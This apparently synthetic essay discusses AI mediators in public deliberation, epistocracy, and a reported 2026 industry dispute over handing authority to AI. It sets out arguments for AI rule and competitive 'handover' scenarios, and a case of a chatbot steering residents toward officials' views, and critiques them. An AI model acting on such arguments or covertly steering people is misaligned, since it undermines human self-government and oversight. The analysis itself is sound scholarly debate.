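# Whose values an AI system mediating public deliberation should serve, and who should control it

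## What an AI mediator does and where values enter it

Public deliberation is discussion in which citizens exchange reasons about a public question before anyone decides it. Governments, think tanks and technology companies now use AI systems to mediate such discussions. An AI mediator works between participants, or between citizens and decision-makers, and summarises what people have said, drafts statements for them, facilitates their discussion or gives them information. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) draws on cases from 22 countries and lists sorting public comments, chatbots and automatic translation as the most widespread uses. A mediator selects and words what other people will read, so somebody's values shape its output. People disagree about whose values those should be and who should control the system.

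Much of AI mediation's appeal is its speed. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, illustrates the need for speed with the reform of kidney allocation in the United States, where software ranks waiting patients whenever a donated kidney becomes available. The United Network for Organ Sharing, the nonprofit that runs the system, began to rewrite the ranking rules in 2003. The early favourite was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. David Robinson, who wrote a book about the reform, recalls in the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book* that doctors liked this idea but people at public meetings rejected it. Strictly maximising years of life would have shut out many older patients and counted against people whose health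 had suffered from poor access to medical care. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), one patient objected that favouring the young penalised those who had kept their kidneys working longer through healthy habits. A later proposal met a government objection under age-discrimination law, and a compromise system started in late 2014, about eleven years after the rewrite began.

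How to weigh total years of life against an equal chance for each patient was a moral choice that medical data could not have settled. The people who would live under the rule changed that choice, but slowly. Tessler and colleagues say the process took 20 years, though the dates from Robinson and Stanford HAI suggest ten or eleven. Even that is long for patients on dialysis, a fifth of whom die within the first year, by Robinson's figure. An AI mediator might have shortened the reading and drafting, but it would not have addressed the legal objection.

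### What deliberation adds to voting and polling

A vote records the preferences people already have. A poll does the same for a sample, usually on a handful of questions, and the answers can shift with the wording. Deliberation aims to develop these preferences into considered judgements, meaning what people think after receiving information and hearing opposing reasons. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again to see how their opinions have changed.

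Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, review studies of such forums, which find that participants learn facts, move towards more moderate positions and become readier to accept outcomes they did not want. All three are advocates, and much of their evidence comes from well-staffed events with trained facilitators, so we should not expect the same results from a website with a comment box. The staffing also keeps the events small. A typical assembly has 50 to 200 members, and even a well-funded deliberative poll reaches only a few hundred people.

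James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, sees a general problem here, which others call Fishkin's trilemma. Democracies aim for political equality, participation and deliberation, but an institution that secures any two tends to lose the third. In *Deliberative Democracy*, Fishkin defines political equality as the equal consideration of everyone's views. Deliberation requires conditions in which people form those views from good information, good-faith discussion and a balanced account of the competing arguments. Participation means that as many people as possible take part. A mass election provides equality and participation, but voters may not have deliberated. An open online forum can offer participation and some deliberation, but organised interests may drown out everyone else. In a deliberative poll, members deliberate as equals, but the rest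 of the population does not take part.

AI looks like a solution because it can read every contribution, while no human mediator can condense a thousand written opinions into one text. Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that an AI tool roughly halved the time officials in Cambridge, England, needed to analyse responses to a consultation in 2024. But reading opinions faster does not make people deliberate. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people around Bowling Green, Kentucky, posted ideas for the area's future and voted more than a million times on one another's suggestions. Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the AI tool used there, calls this the largest town hall in United States history in *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*. The voting ran on Polis, an open-source platform that deliberately has no reply function. By Fishkin's definitions, the exercise produced a lot of participation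 but little deliberation.

### Who builds, runs and orders a mediator

Three roles recur in these projects. The developer builds the AI model or tool. The operator configures it and runs it in a given process. The commissioning body orders the process and receives the result.

Camden, a London borough, is a fairly clear example. Its council commissioned an online conversation about adult social care, the support adults may need because of age, illness or disability, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026. The think tank Demos led the trial, and New Local, a partner in the project, names CASM Technology, PSi and Remesh as the technology partners. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded the trial.

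The roles were less clear in Bowling Green. Warren County's government received the result, a local strategy firm called Innovation Engine ran much of the project, and Jigsaw supplied Sensemaker, the tool that sorted and summarised the ideas. But PBS reports that Jigsaw approached the county's elected head, Doug Gorman, and accounts differ on who led. Jigsaw says it launched the conversation in partnership with the firm. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes the firm as supporting Jigsaw, while Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* credits the county government with building the website. A developer that seeks out its own client gains some say over choices the commissioning body would otherwise make.

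### One street, from question to report

Suppose a council is considering whether to close its main shopping street to cars, and hires a firm to run an AI-mediated process.

**Setting the question.** The council normally picks the wording of the question, and no wording is neutral. "Should we close the street?" calls for a yes or a no. "How can we make the street safer?" brings in speed limits and crossings, and "What would bring shoppers back?" favours traders. Camden asked residents what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care, which draws out hopes more readily than what anyone would pay. A frame can also hide problems, as it did in the kidney reform. Stanford HAI notes that the argument over fairness between patients absorbed most of the attention and few people looked at the arbitrary borders between donation areas, although waiting times could differ as much as twentyfold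 from one area to another.

**Choosing participants.** The street matters to the people who live on it, shopkeepers, bus passengers, drivers who cut through and disabled visitors who need to park nearby. The council decides who counts as affected, and the operator recruits them. An open invitation brings in whoever chooses to answer. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) reports that 67% of the 1,200 or more people in the opening phase were women. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* explains that a panel of 41 was then drawn at random from those respondents to reflect the borough's population. Such a draw can correct for sex or ethnicity, but not for willingness to respond in the first place. In Bowling Green, the organisers stored no demographic data, which protected privacy but meant nobody could check how closely the participants resembled the county's population.

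Supplying information to participants means deciding whether the briefing covers shop takings, air pollution, ambulance response times or all of these, and in what order. The operator usually decides, with the council looking on. If participants can ask a chatbot questions, the developer makes part of that choice too, because training shapes what the model treats as relevant. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which language models express values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Tessler and colleagues are interested in an AI "expert on tap" for deliberators, but see a delicate balance between informing a discussion and "cooking the books".

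**Collecting views.** The operator chooses the format, and each format favours some participants. Short statements with votes suit people who are good at slogans, written submissions suit fluent writers, and live discussion suits confident speakers. Removing the reply button, as Polis does, prevents quarrels but also stops participants from answering each other's arguments. Camden's panel held some of its discussions by audio only, partly to see whether people would speak more freely, but several members told Demos they would have preferred to see one another.

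**Drafting.** The mediator next turns several hundred comments into a group statement, a text that tries to express what the group can jointly endorse. "Residents support closure, provided deliveries can continue" and "Residents support closure, but traders fear for their livelihoods" might both be accurate, but they would leave a councillor with different impressions. The developer's training and the operator's instructions together determine which one the mediator writes. Enríquez and colleagues prefer systems that find agreement among statements people have written themselves, because an AI-generated consensus statement may replace the participants' own work. Human editors face the same choices. Camden's project team condensed 142 proposed actions into 71, and the council wrote the summaries of the residents' ten priorities.

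**Combining.** Suppose 70 participants strongly favour closing a street completely, 30 would hate it, and everyone could accept closing it at weekends. An aggregation rule, the procedure that turns individual ratings or rankings into one group result, may choose full closure if it adds up satisfaction and weekend closure if it protects the least satisfied. The developer usually builds the rule in, or the operator selects it. Some mediators, including Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, apply the rule to a preference model's predictions of how each participant would rank the drafts, so the result also depends on how accurate those predictions are. A show of hands also needs a threshold. In Camden, the residents' panel made this value choice itself when it set its own threshold and counted 73% agreement as consensus.

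**Reporting.** The operator writes up the result, and the commissioning body decides what to do with it. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. In Bowling Green, Sensemaker first sorted about 4,000 ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Volunteers in eight groups then combined these with their own analysis, and Innovation Engine, guided by a steering committee, reduced the groups' recommendations to nine priority initiatives. One of the nine is a coordinated effort to tell the area's story with "oneness". None of the nine headings mentions traffic relief on Scottsville Road, although Innovation Engine (2025), in *We Asked. You answered*, had listed it among the things it heard about a lot. Nobody need have suppressed it, since the volunteers' job was to add their own judgement. But a resident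 who reads the nine headings cannot tell which priorities came from the public vote and which came from the committee. In Camden, residents ended their process with a list of expectations, which Camden Council officials asked the borough's Cabinet to note.

### Values served and control held

Whose values a mediator serves depends on which judgement its output is supposed to follow. In the street example, that could be the residents' considered judgement, the traffic engineers' view of the best outcome, or the council's existing policy. Who controls the mediator depends on who can choose the model, rewrite its instructions, see the raw comments and switch the system off. The people who control a mediator may not be the people whose values it serves. For example, a company may run a system that it built to reflect participants faithfully, or a residents' association may own one and tell it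 to follow the engineers.

Settling whose values a mediator serves therefore leaves open who controls it, and vice versa. A faithful design gives little protection if the company can change it without telling anyone. Public ownership guarantees little by itself either, because a council that has already made up its mind can configure a mediator to favour its position. Steering, meaning any movement of a group's decision through the mediator, can also happen unintentionally, through a careless briefing or a poor summary. It can undermine legitimacy, the quality that gives people reason to accept a decision as binding even when they disagree with it. A trader who loses the argument about the street has less reason to accept the closure if the summary misreported the traders' objections, whoever ran the software.

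Different parties can also control different parts of the same system. After the trial, Camden Council said it would look for customisable, open-source tools where possible, and Bertelsmann Stiftung counts dependence on proprietary systems among the risks for public bodies. But open-source tools can still depend on proprietary models. Anyone can inspect Sensemaker's open-source code for sorting comments into topics, but in Bowling Green it relied on Gemini, Google's proprietary model, to do the sorting.

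Two rival designs differ over whose judgement should prevail. Under the elite guidance model, the AI steers policy or the public according to the judgement of experts, officials or the system itself, on the grounds that they are more likely to be right. Under the participatory deliberative model, the AI helps citizens form and express their own judgement without adding its own. There is a separate dispute over where in a democracy such systems belong. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue that language models should be kept away from formal democratic decisions, though they may strengthen the informal discussion around them. Enríquez and colleagues endorse this view while defending AI-assisted deliberation, which is consistent only if a summary given to a Cabinet still counts as informal.

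## The case for guidance by experts or by better judgement than the public's

The elite guidance model starts from how little most voters know about the policies they vote on. In *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, Gibbons (2022) describes the worry that ignorant voters can unintentionally vote against their own interests, and that politicians who need their votes will often give them the bad policies they ask for. An AI mediator that faithfully reports what people think will also report their mistakes. Suppose most residents in the street example believe that a closure would ruin the shops, but takings rose on every comparable street that was closed. A faithful summary would report this fear. A traffic engineer, or an AI with the figures, could correct it, and the traders might end up better off.

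Epistocracy, or rule by those more likely to decide correctly, applies this reasoning to government. The philosopher David Estlund coined the word in 2003, but others had recommended such rule for more than two thousand years.

### From Plato's guardians to Brennan's competent voters

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm and ignore the one person aboard who can navigate. His remedy is a small class of guardians. The best of them study mathematics for ten years and philosophy for five, hold lesser offices for fifteen, and begin to rule at fifty. The guardians own no private property, so they have little to gain by ruling badly. Arguments for AI rule also appeal to learning and the absence of private interest, since a machine could have the learning and owns no property.

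John Stuart Mill wanted nearly everyone to vote, but he wanted some people to have more votes than others. In an 1859 pamphlet he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer, doctor or clergyman. He treated occupation as rough evidence of mental ability and refused to use wealth that way. He also thought the educated should never have enough extra votes to pass laws for the benefit of their own class.

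The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that nobody, however intelligent, has direct experience of most of what a modern government deals with, so people act on pictures in their heads that come from newspapers and stereotypes. He proposed an expert bureau for each federal department to gather and analyse facts for the officials who decide. The investigators would have secure jobs and budgets and would stay out of policy, to protect them from pressure to produce convenient findings. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he limited ordinary citizens' role largely to supporting one side or the other when insiders disagreed.

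The philosopher John Dewey agreed with much of this diagnosis but rejected the proposed solution. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he compared the public to the wearer of a shoe, who knows that it pinches and where, even though the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He argued that experts who lose touch with the public become a class with interests of its own. He wanted experts to find and publish facts, and better conditions for debate, so that the public could judge what those facts meant for its own life.

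AI strengthens Lippmann's case for guidance by experts. A bureau in 1922 would have struggled to read thousands of ideas like those from Bowling Green, but a language model can read them in an afternoon. If people can report every problem a policy causes them, perhaps they need not choose the policy. But this argument treats the public's contribution as a set of complaints for someone else to act on. At the public meetings on the kidney reform, people described the harm the proposed rule would do, but they also disputed what a fair rule would be, and medical training had not made the doctors experts on that question.

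The best-known epistocrat today is the American philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues from the rights of the governed. The National Interest's *Against Democracy* sets out his comparison of an electorate to a jury. If jurors reached a verdict carelessly or in bad faith, we would demand a retrial, because the defendant's property, liberty and perhaps life are at stake. An electorate also decides about taxes, laws and wars, and imposes the result on people who never agreed to it. So voters owe everyone else the same care, but they do not seem to take it. Brennan's possible remedies include a competence test for voters, extra votes for those who know more and a council of experts with a veto. His argument is harder to answer than Plato's because it requires only that people have a right not to suffer the decisions of an incompetent body, not that anyone is wise enough to deserve power.

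### Four jobs for an AI guide

An AI could take the expert's place in four quite different ways, and an objection that defeats one may miss the others.

The most radical version is an AI that makes political decisions itself. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, imagines an "algocrat" that has read every digitised text, from Confucius to patent filings, and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It takes account of what citizens want, but judges which of their wants should count. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines a gentler system called Landru, which designs policy from surveys and social media. Politicians voluntarily start to copy Landru's proposals because the proposals are better. When one politician later departs from its advice and things go badly, outraged citizens vote to defer to Landru automatically.

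Some of the public might welcome AI politicians. Lechterman cites a 2021 IE University survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. In 2018 a chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency. Lechterman doubts that a chatbot could negotiate with other politicians, run a staff or sit on committees, but he grants that a more advanced AI agent might do all of this better than most humans.

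An AI that advises leaves the decision to officials or an assembly. Some judges already use AI this way. Schneier's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* mentions a Colombian judge who used it to help make a ruling in 2023 and an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, who began asking it in 2024 for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes.

*Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) makes the fullest case for using language models as advisers in democratic assemblies, and much of it rests on the problems with human advice. Experts are scarce, especially in poor countries, and an assembly has to find them, schedule them and make do with a written report or a short hearing. A language model can answer every member at once, at any hour. It can explain technical findings in ordinary words, take follow-up questions until a member has what she needs, and connect economics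 with law or computer science, while human specialists are reluctant to leave their own fields. Špecián adds that a model has no career to protect and is not paid by industry.

Špecián does not think the model is neutral, though. He worries less about its factual errors than about its values, because an adviser has to select, rank and frame what it presents, and a model trained by someone else may do this by standards the assembly does not share. He relies on the assembly to guard against this, because members argue over the advice before they vote, as they already do with advice from fallible humans. He would add special training for the advisory role, help for members with framing questions, and rival AI advisers that debate in front of the members.

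A third kind of AI guide uses its briefings, its choice of arguments and its replies to questions to lead the public towards the experts' conclusions, though citizens still vote. In the street example, the council's chatbot would keep trying to persuade residents until they shared the engineers' view of the closure. Defenders can call this teaching, because people who change their minds after learning something true have not lost their own judgement, and a good teacher usually knows what conclusion a lesson will reach. Whether it is teaching or manipulation depends on whether the chatbot would still give residents the evidence if it pointed away from the engineers' view, and residents cannot check that from the conversation alone. One could also judge the chatbot by comparing its influence with how people's views change when they deliberate without it, which is roughly the approach of the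 DeliberationBench benchmark.

The last kind estimates what people would want if they knew more. Brennan has proposed a version without AI, which he calls enlightened preference voting. Everyone votes and takes a short quiz on basic political facts. Statisticians then compare people who are alike in traits such as income, sex and age but differ in their scores, and estimate how the whole electorate would have voted with full marks. Suppose 30% of low-income residents with poor scores favour closing the street, against 50% of low-income residents with high scores. The calculation counts the whole group as 50% in favour. It compares each group only with its own better-informed members, so it does not give the well-off more power. It does assume that knowledge explains the gap. If the high scorers favour closure more because they live further from the street, the calculation treats an effect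 of location as an effect of knowledge.

An AI that interviewed every resident could greatly refine this estimate. A deliberative poll pursues the same aim more directly, by having real people deliberate. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) accepts AI-assisted collective judgements as tools to help a public discover what it thinks, but calls any binding use of them profoundly disempowering.

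### Whether there is a right answer to find

Estlund divides the case for epistocracy into three claims: that some answers to political questions are better than others by a standard that does not depend on how people vote, that some people know those answers better than most, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. Estlund disputes the third claim, but other critics reject the first. They hold that on climate policy, health care or street begging there is no correct answer for an expert or a computer to find, because people disagree about what matters and not only about what works.

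Defenders of guidance have a good reply to the sweeping form of this objection. Most political questions have factual parts, such as whether a bridge will carry the traffic or whether a drug works, and voters who get those parts wrong will miss their own goals. Some answers are also worse than others even when no single answer is best. A rule for allocating kidneys that ignored blood type would be bad whether one cared most about years of life or about equal chances. But the reply doesn't extend to how those two aims should be weighed against each other, which no data can settle.

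Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, tests whether language models reason well about questions that have no checkable answers. Developers have trained recent models largely on problems with checkable answers, chiefly in mathematics and programming, and Flechtner sees no reason to expect the skill this builds to carry over to other questions. Since nobody can mark the conclusions right or wrong, he uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. It measures how consistently the members of a group connect their reasons with their conclusions, without judging the conclusions themselves.

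Members first rate a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40 statements about the issue, and rank a shorter list of policies. For each pair of members, researchers calculate how similar the two sets of ratings are and how similar the two rankings are. Each similarity is a Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. The index for the group is

$$DRI = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j)\right|$$

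where *C* stands for a member's ratings of the considerations, *P* for the same member's ranking of the policies, ρ for the correlation between two members, and *n<sub>p</sub>* for the number of pairs. The sum runs over all pairs. A group scores 1 if every pair agrees about policies exactly as much as it agrees about reasons.

Ana and Ben, for example, are discussing the shopping street, and their ratings of the considerations have a correlation of 0.8. Ana ranks the options in the order full closure, weekend closure, lower speed limit, no change. Ben's order is weekend closure, lower speed limit, full closure, no change. The correlation between their rankings is 0.4. With only one pair, the index is 1 − 2 × |0.8 − 0.4| = 0.2. After they talk, Ben sees that full closure serves the things he cares about better than a speed limit would, and moves it up to second place. Their rankings now correlate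 at 0.8. The index rises to 1 because they now agree about the options as much as they agree about the considerations, although their first choices still differ. Two people who disagreed about nearly everything, with correlations of −0.8 for both ratings and rankings, would also score 1.

### Five AI agents in a citizens' assembly

Flechtner had groups of five AI agents discuss 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, including a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, Swiss health care and begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. He used 11 model configurations. Nine were versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, most of which their developers have since replaced, and two mixed agents from different families. He ran each configuration on each topic five times under each of three conditions, for 1,980 runs in all. In the first condition, the agents only took a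 survey twice. In the second, he told them to deliberate but not how. In the third, he also gave them detailed advice to be respectful, give reasons, seek the common good and avoid premature consensus. The agents spoke in two rounds, and Flechtner compared their survey answers with those of 407 people who took part in the original assemblies.

On an automatic measure of whether speakers give reasons and respect one another, the agents averaged 2.94 out of 4, against 2.98 for human participants in a European deliberative poll. Their reasoning improved much less than that of the human assemblies. The Deliberative Reason Index rose by about 0.03 for agents given the detailed instructions, compared with about 0.10 in the assemblies. The agents' scores rose most on the Fremantle bridge, where it is fairly clear which facts favour which design, and fell on Swiss health care and begging. Twelve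 topics are too few to prove that pattern, and no single topic's result remained statistically significant after Flechtner's correction for multiple tests. But the pattern fits the limits of the guidance reply above, since the agents did best where facts could settle most of the question.

The largest gap was in the variety of views, which Flechtner measured as the average distance between members' survey answers before and after they talked.

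| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human assemblies | 18.78 | 17.57 | −1.21 |
| AI agents, bare instruction | 6.56 | 6.93 | +0.37 |
| AI agents, detailed instructions | 6.51 | 6.77 | +0.26 |

Humans began far apart and moved somewhat closer, while the agents began with about a third of the human spread and drifted slightly apart. In the transcripts, the agents rarely defended incompatible positions. Their apparent disagreements were mostly different agents working out different parts of the same view.

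Some of this follows from the design, because five copies of one model, with the same instructions and no randomness in their choice of words, are bound to resemble one another. In Flechtner's tests, groups that mixed models from different companies reached a spread of about 9.5, still only half the human figure. In a pilot of 60 discussions, he gave the agents characters based on clusters of real participants' answers. That raised the spread to 27.7, well above the human level, but the Deliberative Reason Index did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations, but their policy rankings did not change. Human participants had changed their views on both, and more on the policies. The difference may be partly because the second survey showed each agent its own earlier answers, which could have anchored it to them.

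The study is strong evidence against letting AI agents deliberate in place of citizens. It also casts doubt on estimating informed opinion by simulating a town's residents, because the simulated residents would mostly share one outlook and, if given different outlooks, would not change their minds as people do.

These runs are much weaker evidence about AI as an adviser, because nobody received advice in them. They cannot show whether a model's briefing would leave councillors better or worse informed than an engineer's. An adviser also does not need to match the variety of a citizens' assembly if the assembly is there to supply it. Flechtner himself accepts AI for gathering information, translating and prompting people to consider points they have missed, so long as humans keep the authority to decide what counts as a good reason. The results do bear on Špecián's rival advisers. Without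 assigned sides, several AI advisers might give an assembly the same opinion, which members could mistake for independent confirmation. Assigning each adviser a side should help, as the pilot suggests, because the humans rather than the agents would then have to reconcile the sides.

### Knowing better and being entitled to rule

Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that even if an AI did know better than the public, this would not put it in charge. He calls the step from knowing what should happen to having a right to make it happen the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking, but that does not entitle the doctor to search the patient's pockets. Because laws rest on force, in Estlund's view they need a justification that every reasonable citizen could accept, and reasonable citizens will always disagree about who the experts are.

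He also raises the demographic objection. Educated people differ from everyone else in class, race and other ways, and they may have biases that nobody has noticed yet, which would remain even after correcting for the known ones.

Epistocrats have replies to both points. Brennan can agree that knowledge gives nobody a right to command, because he argues for denying power to the incompetent, not for awarding it to the wise. Somebody would still have to run the competence test, however. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* argues that some forms of epistocracy escape the worry about bias, and that the worry relies on doubtful empirical assumptions when applied to the others. Enlightened preference voting seems to escape it, since it is designed to correct for demographic differences.

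Estlund's point also has little force against an adviser, which gives no orders. But an adviser that talks to everyone may still have a kind of power. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask what would be wrong with letting experts choose the values of AI systems that everybody uses. They find the charge of illegitimate authority weaker than the charge of illegitimate coercion. Even the charge of coercion succeeds only if an AI's values can coerce its users, the coercion would be illegitimate, and a democratic choice of values would remedy it while an expert choice could not. A chatbot that leans towards the engineers doesn't coerce people who can stop using it, but it may coerce a resident who has to live with the closure that its summary helped to bring about.

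Lechterman shows that much of the usual defence of democracy depends on the rulers being human. Some people value democracy for its results, because democracies tend to respect rights and settle conflicts peacefully. If an AI ruler produced better results, they would have to regard handing it power as a moral duty. Others value democracy because it treats citizens as equals, whereas rule by a king or a party implies that everyone else is inferior. Rule by an AI would not place any human above another, because all humans would equally lack power.

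Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, uses the case of AI rule to look for a fault that every form of epistocracy shares. He defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI more likely to decide correctly than any humans, alone or together, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it. If AI rule is still wrong, something else must explain why. Donahue's explanation is that any epistocracy gives a people too little opportunity for what he calls collective moral achievement, a record of meaningful moral accomplishments that they build up as a body. Individuals could still be brave or generous under a perfect AI, but citizens who argued about slavery and voted to abolish it would have achieved something together that they would not have achieved if an AI had abolished it for them. Donahue concludes that epistocracy is fundamentally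 flawed however capable its ruler, and that democracy is valuable partly because it gives a people the chance for such achievements.

Supporters of guidance can reply that other people suffer while citizens work towards justice by themselves. Slaves remain slaves while citizens slowly argue their way to abolition, and it would be odd to ask the slaves to wait so that the nation can take credit. Donahue's objection gives a reason to want democracy but doesn't establish how much injustice that reason outweighs. Lechterman leaves a similar question open. He considers the view that citizens under AI rule would feel alienated because the laws would not be their own work, but admits that many might accept this alienation in return for a large reduction in injustice. Both objections are strongest when the AI's advantage is small, and neither applies to an adviser that lets the people decide whether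 to act.

### Why a community might need to authorise its decisions

Slater's objection is closer to everyday experience. Suppose an assistant orders new office furniture without asking, and it is exactly what the employer would have chosen. The employer can still feel wronged, because nobody authorised the purchase. Even if the employer had told the assistant to handle such things, the choice would not quite be the employer's own. Slater thinks the same holds for a community. He stipulates that Landru's laws are good and that the public, fully informed, would have chosen them, but he argues that people who have delegated everything no longer take responsibility for the shape of their lives, as autonomy requires.

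Slater's argument also counts against some kinds of public deliberation. He developed it to oppose the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected politicians with assemblies of about 300 citizens chosen by lot, each assembly making law in one policy area. The members would deliberate, but the millions of people outside would not have authorised the result. Slater would let an assembly or an AI draft proposals, provided the public votes regularly and can learn the reasons behind each one. A vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru would be too infrequent. A system whose reasoning nobody can explain would also fail these conditions, because people cannot authorise what they do not understand.

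Supporters of guidance can appeal to that last requirement. Lovett argues that voters' ignorance and irrationality already undermine the conditions for collective autonomy. If authorisation requires understanding, most elections provide little authorisation, and an AI that explained policies well could increase it. This argument strongly supports using AI to inform voters but only weakly supports using it to replace them, because people who know too little to authorise a tax law also know too little to authorise a permanent ruler.

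A well-informed public might still authorise Landru and keep the right to dismiss it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* doubts that such a right would survive, because nobody would feel qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considers superintelligent. Slater's own story supports this doubt, since the public punished the politician for departing from Landru's advice even though the law allowed it. An adviser that has been right for long enough can therefore become a ruler without any change in its formal role. Lazar and Manuali would avoid this danger by keeping language models out of formal decisions from the start.

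### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly over a version of this question in late 2026. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Their reasoning, as Mills describes it, follows the old epistocratic argument, with AI as the expert. Once an AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, they argue, refusing it control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. They compare this to driving, which they say people should do less once self-driving cars are statistically safer.

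Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 Amodei told *The New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans, perhaps based on human values. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

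Rivals had already begun to object, without naming Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all future agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch".

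Amodei answered Mills's report the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reproduces in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Advocates of autocracy, he wrote, have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions. He doubted this, but argued that even if it were true, legitimacy and self-determination should not give way to efficiency or security. He wrote that this argument, which is close to Estlund's position, "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and called his view of such automation mixed. For politics, he pointed to his earlier suggestion that AI could help citizens find common ground while humans still made the decisions. Castro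 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it, and observes that Altman's stated position is much like Amodei's.

Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, offers an explanation in a personal essay, *The Silent Consensus*, for why some people expect a handover even though nearly every leader rejects one. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate and manufacture better than any human competitor. Human managers only slow it down, so its owners give the AI control, and their rivals have to do the same. This could happen without anyone believing that the AI has a right to rule. The blogger thezvi says in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies dislike the idea of a handover but have no better plan. Similar competition could reduce the human role in a town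 hall if councils that checked their AI's advice took months longer than councils that did not.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks makes sense for a car, but it helps less with the decisions that the public deliberates about, because many of them look like tasks. For example, ranking patients for a kidney is life-critical and software already does it, but the ranking depends on the moral choice that people disputed at the public meetings.

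## The case for serving the participants' own judgement

The participatory deliberative model leaves moral choices like the one in the kidney reform to the people who will live with them. Its defenders argue that people who lose a political argument have reason to accept the result only if they could take part in the argument themselves, rather than have an expert do it for them. This defence does not depend on the public knowing best.

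### Legitimacy through reasons

*Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, starts from a debate between the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Jürgen Habermas, who both believed that laws are legitimate to the extent that they result from public deliberation among free and equal people. A vote alone does not meet this standard, because a majority can close the shopping street without telling a trader why her business should bear the cost. If the supporters of closure have to answer her objection, she may still lose, but they will have treated her as someone entitled to an explanation. Many deliberative democrats add the practical argument that open discussion brings in knowledge officials lack, such as when the street's deliveries arrive.

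In Cohen's model, a whole society deliberates like a seminar. Habermas thought this was impossible, and also undesirable because people should be free to associate and argue without an official procedure governing everything they say. He divided public life into two tracks. In parliaments, courts and agencies, people argue under rules that give everyone an equal hearing, and they vote when argument doesn't settle the matter. Elsewhere, in newspapers, clubs and cafés, people talk without such rules and raise the problems and ideas that the institutions later take up. Habermas compared the media and political parties to sluices that let ideas through from one track to the other. An AI mediator that summarises residents' comments for a council would also carry ideas between the tracks.

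Landemore doubts that the informal track works as well as Habermas hoped. Some people never get a hearing, and institutions can distort the public's agenda when they take it up. She reads the Yellow Vest protests, which began in France in 2018 over a fuel tax, as an outburst caused by these failures. President Macron responded with the Great National Debate, two months of discussion in early 2019 that included about 10,000 local meetings, a website for proposals and 21 assemblies of around 100 people chosen by lot. Landemore estimates that about 1.5% of the population took part. But the website did not allow replies, and the local meetings had no facilitators to share out speaking time. Retired people, men and Macron's sympathisers were over-represented, while the working-class people from the edges of cities who had started the protests mostly stayed away.

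### Landemore's proposal for mass deliberation

One of two improvements Landemore considers is mass online deliberation, an idea of the retired engineer Cyril Velikanov. It would bring perhaps hundreds of thousands of people into one virtual room, where an algorithm would group similar proposals and ask randomly chosen participants to moderate and rate them. Landemore would have AI do the sorting, moderating and translating, so that people only had to judge the proposals. But she worries that most participants would scroll through the comments without arguing, and that volunteers would not be representative of the population.

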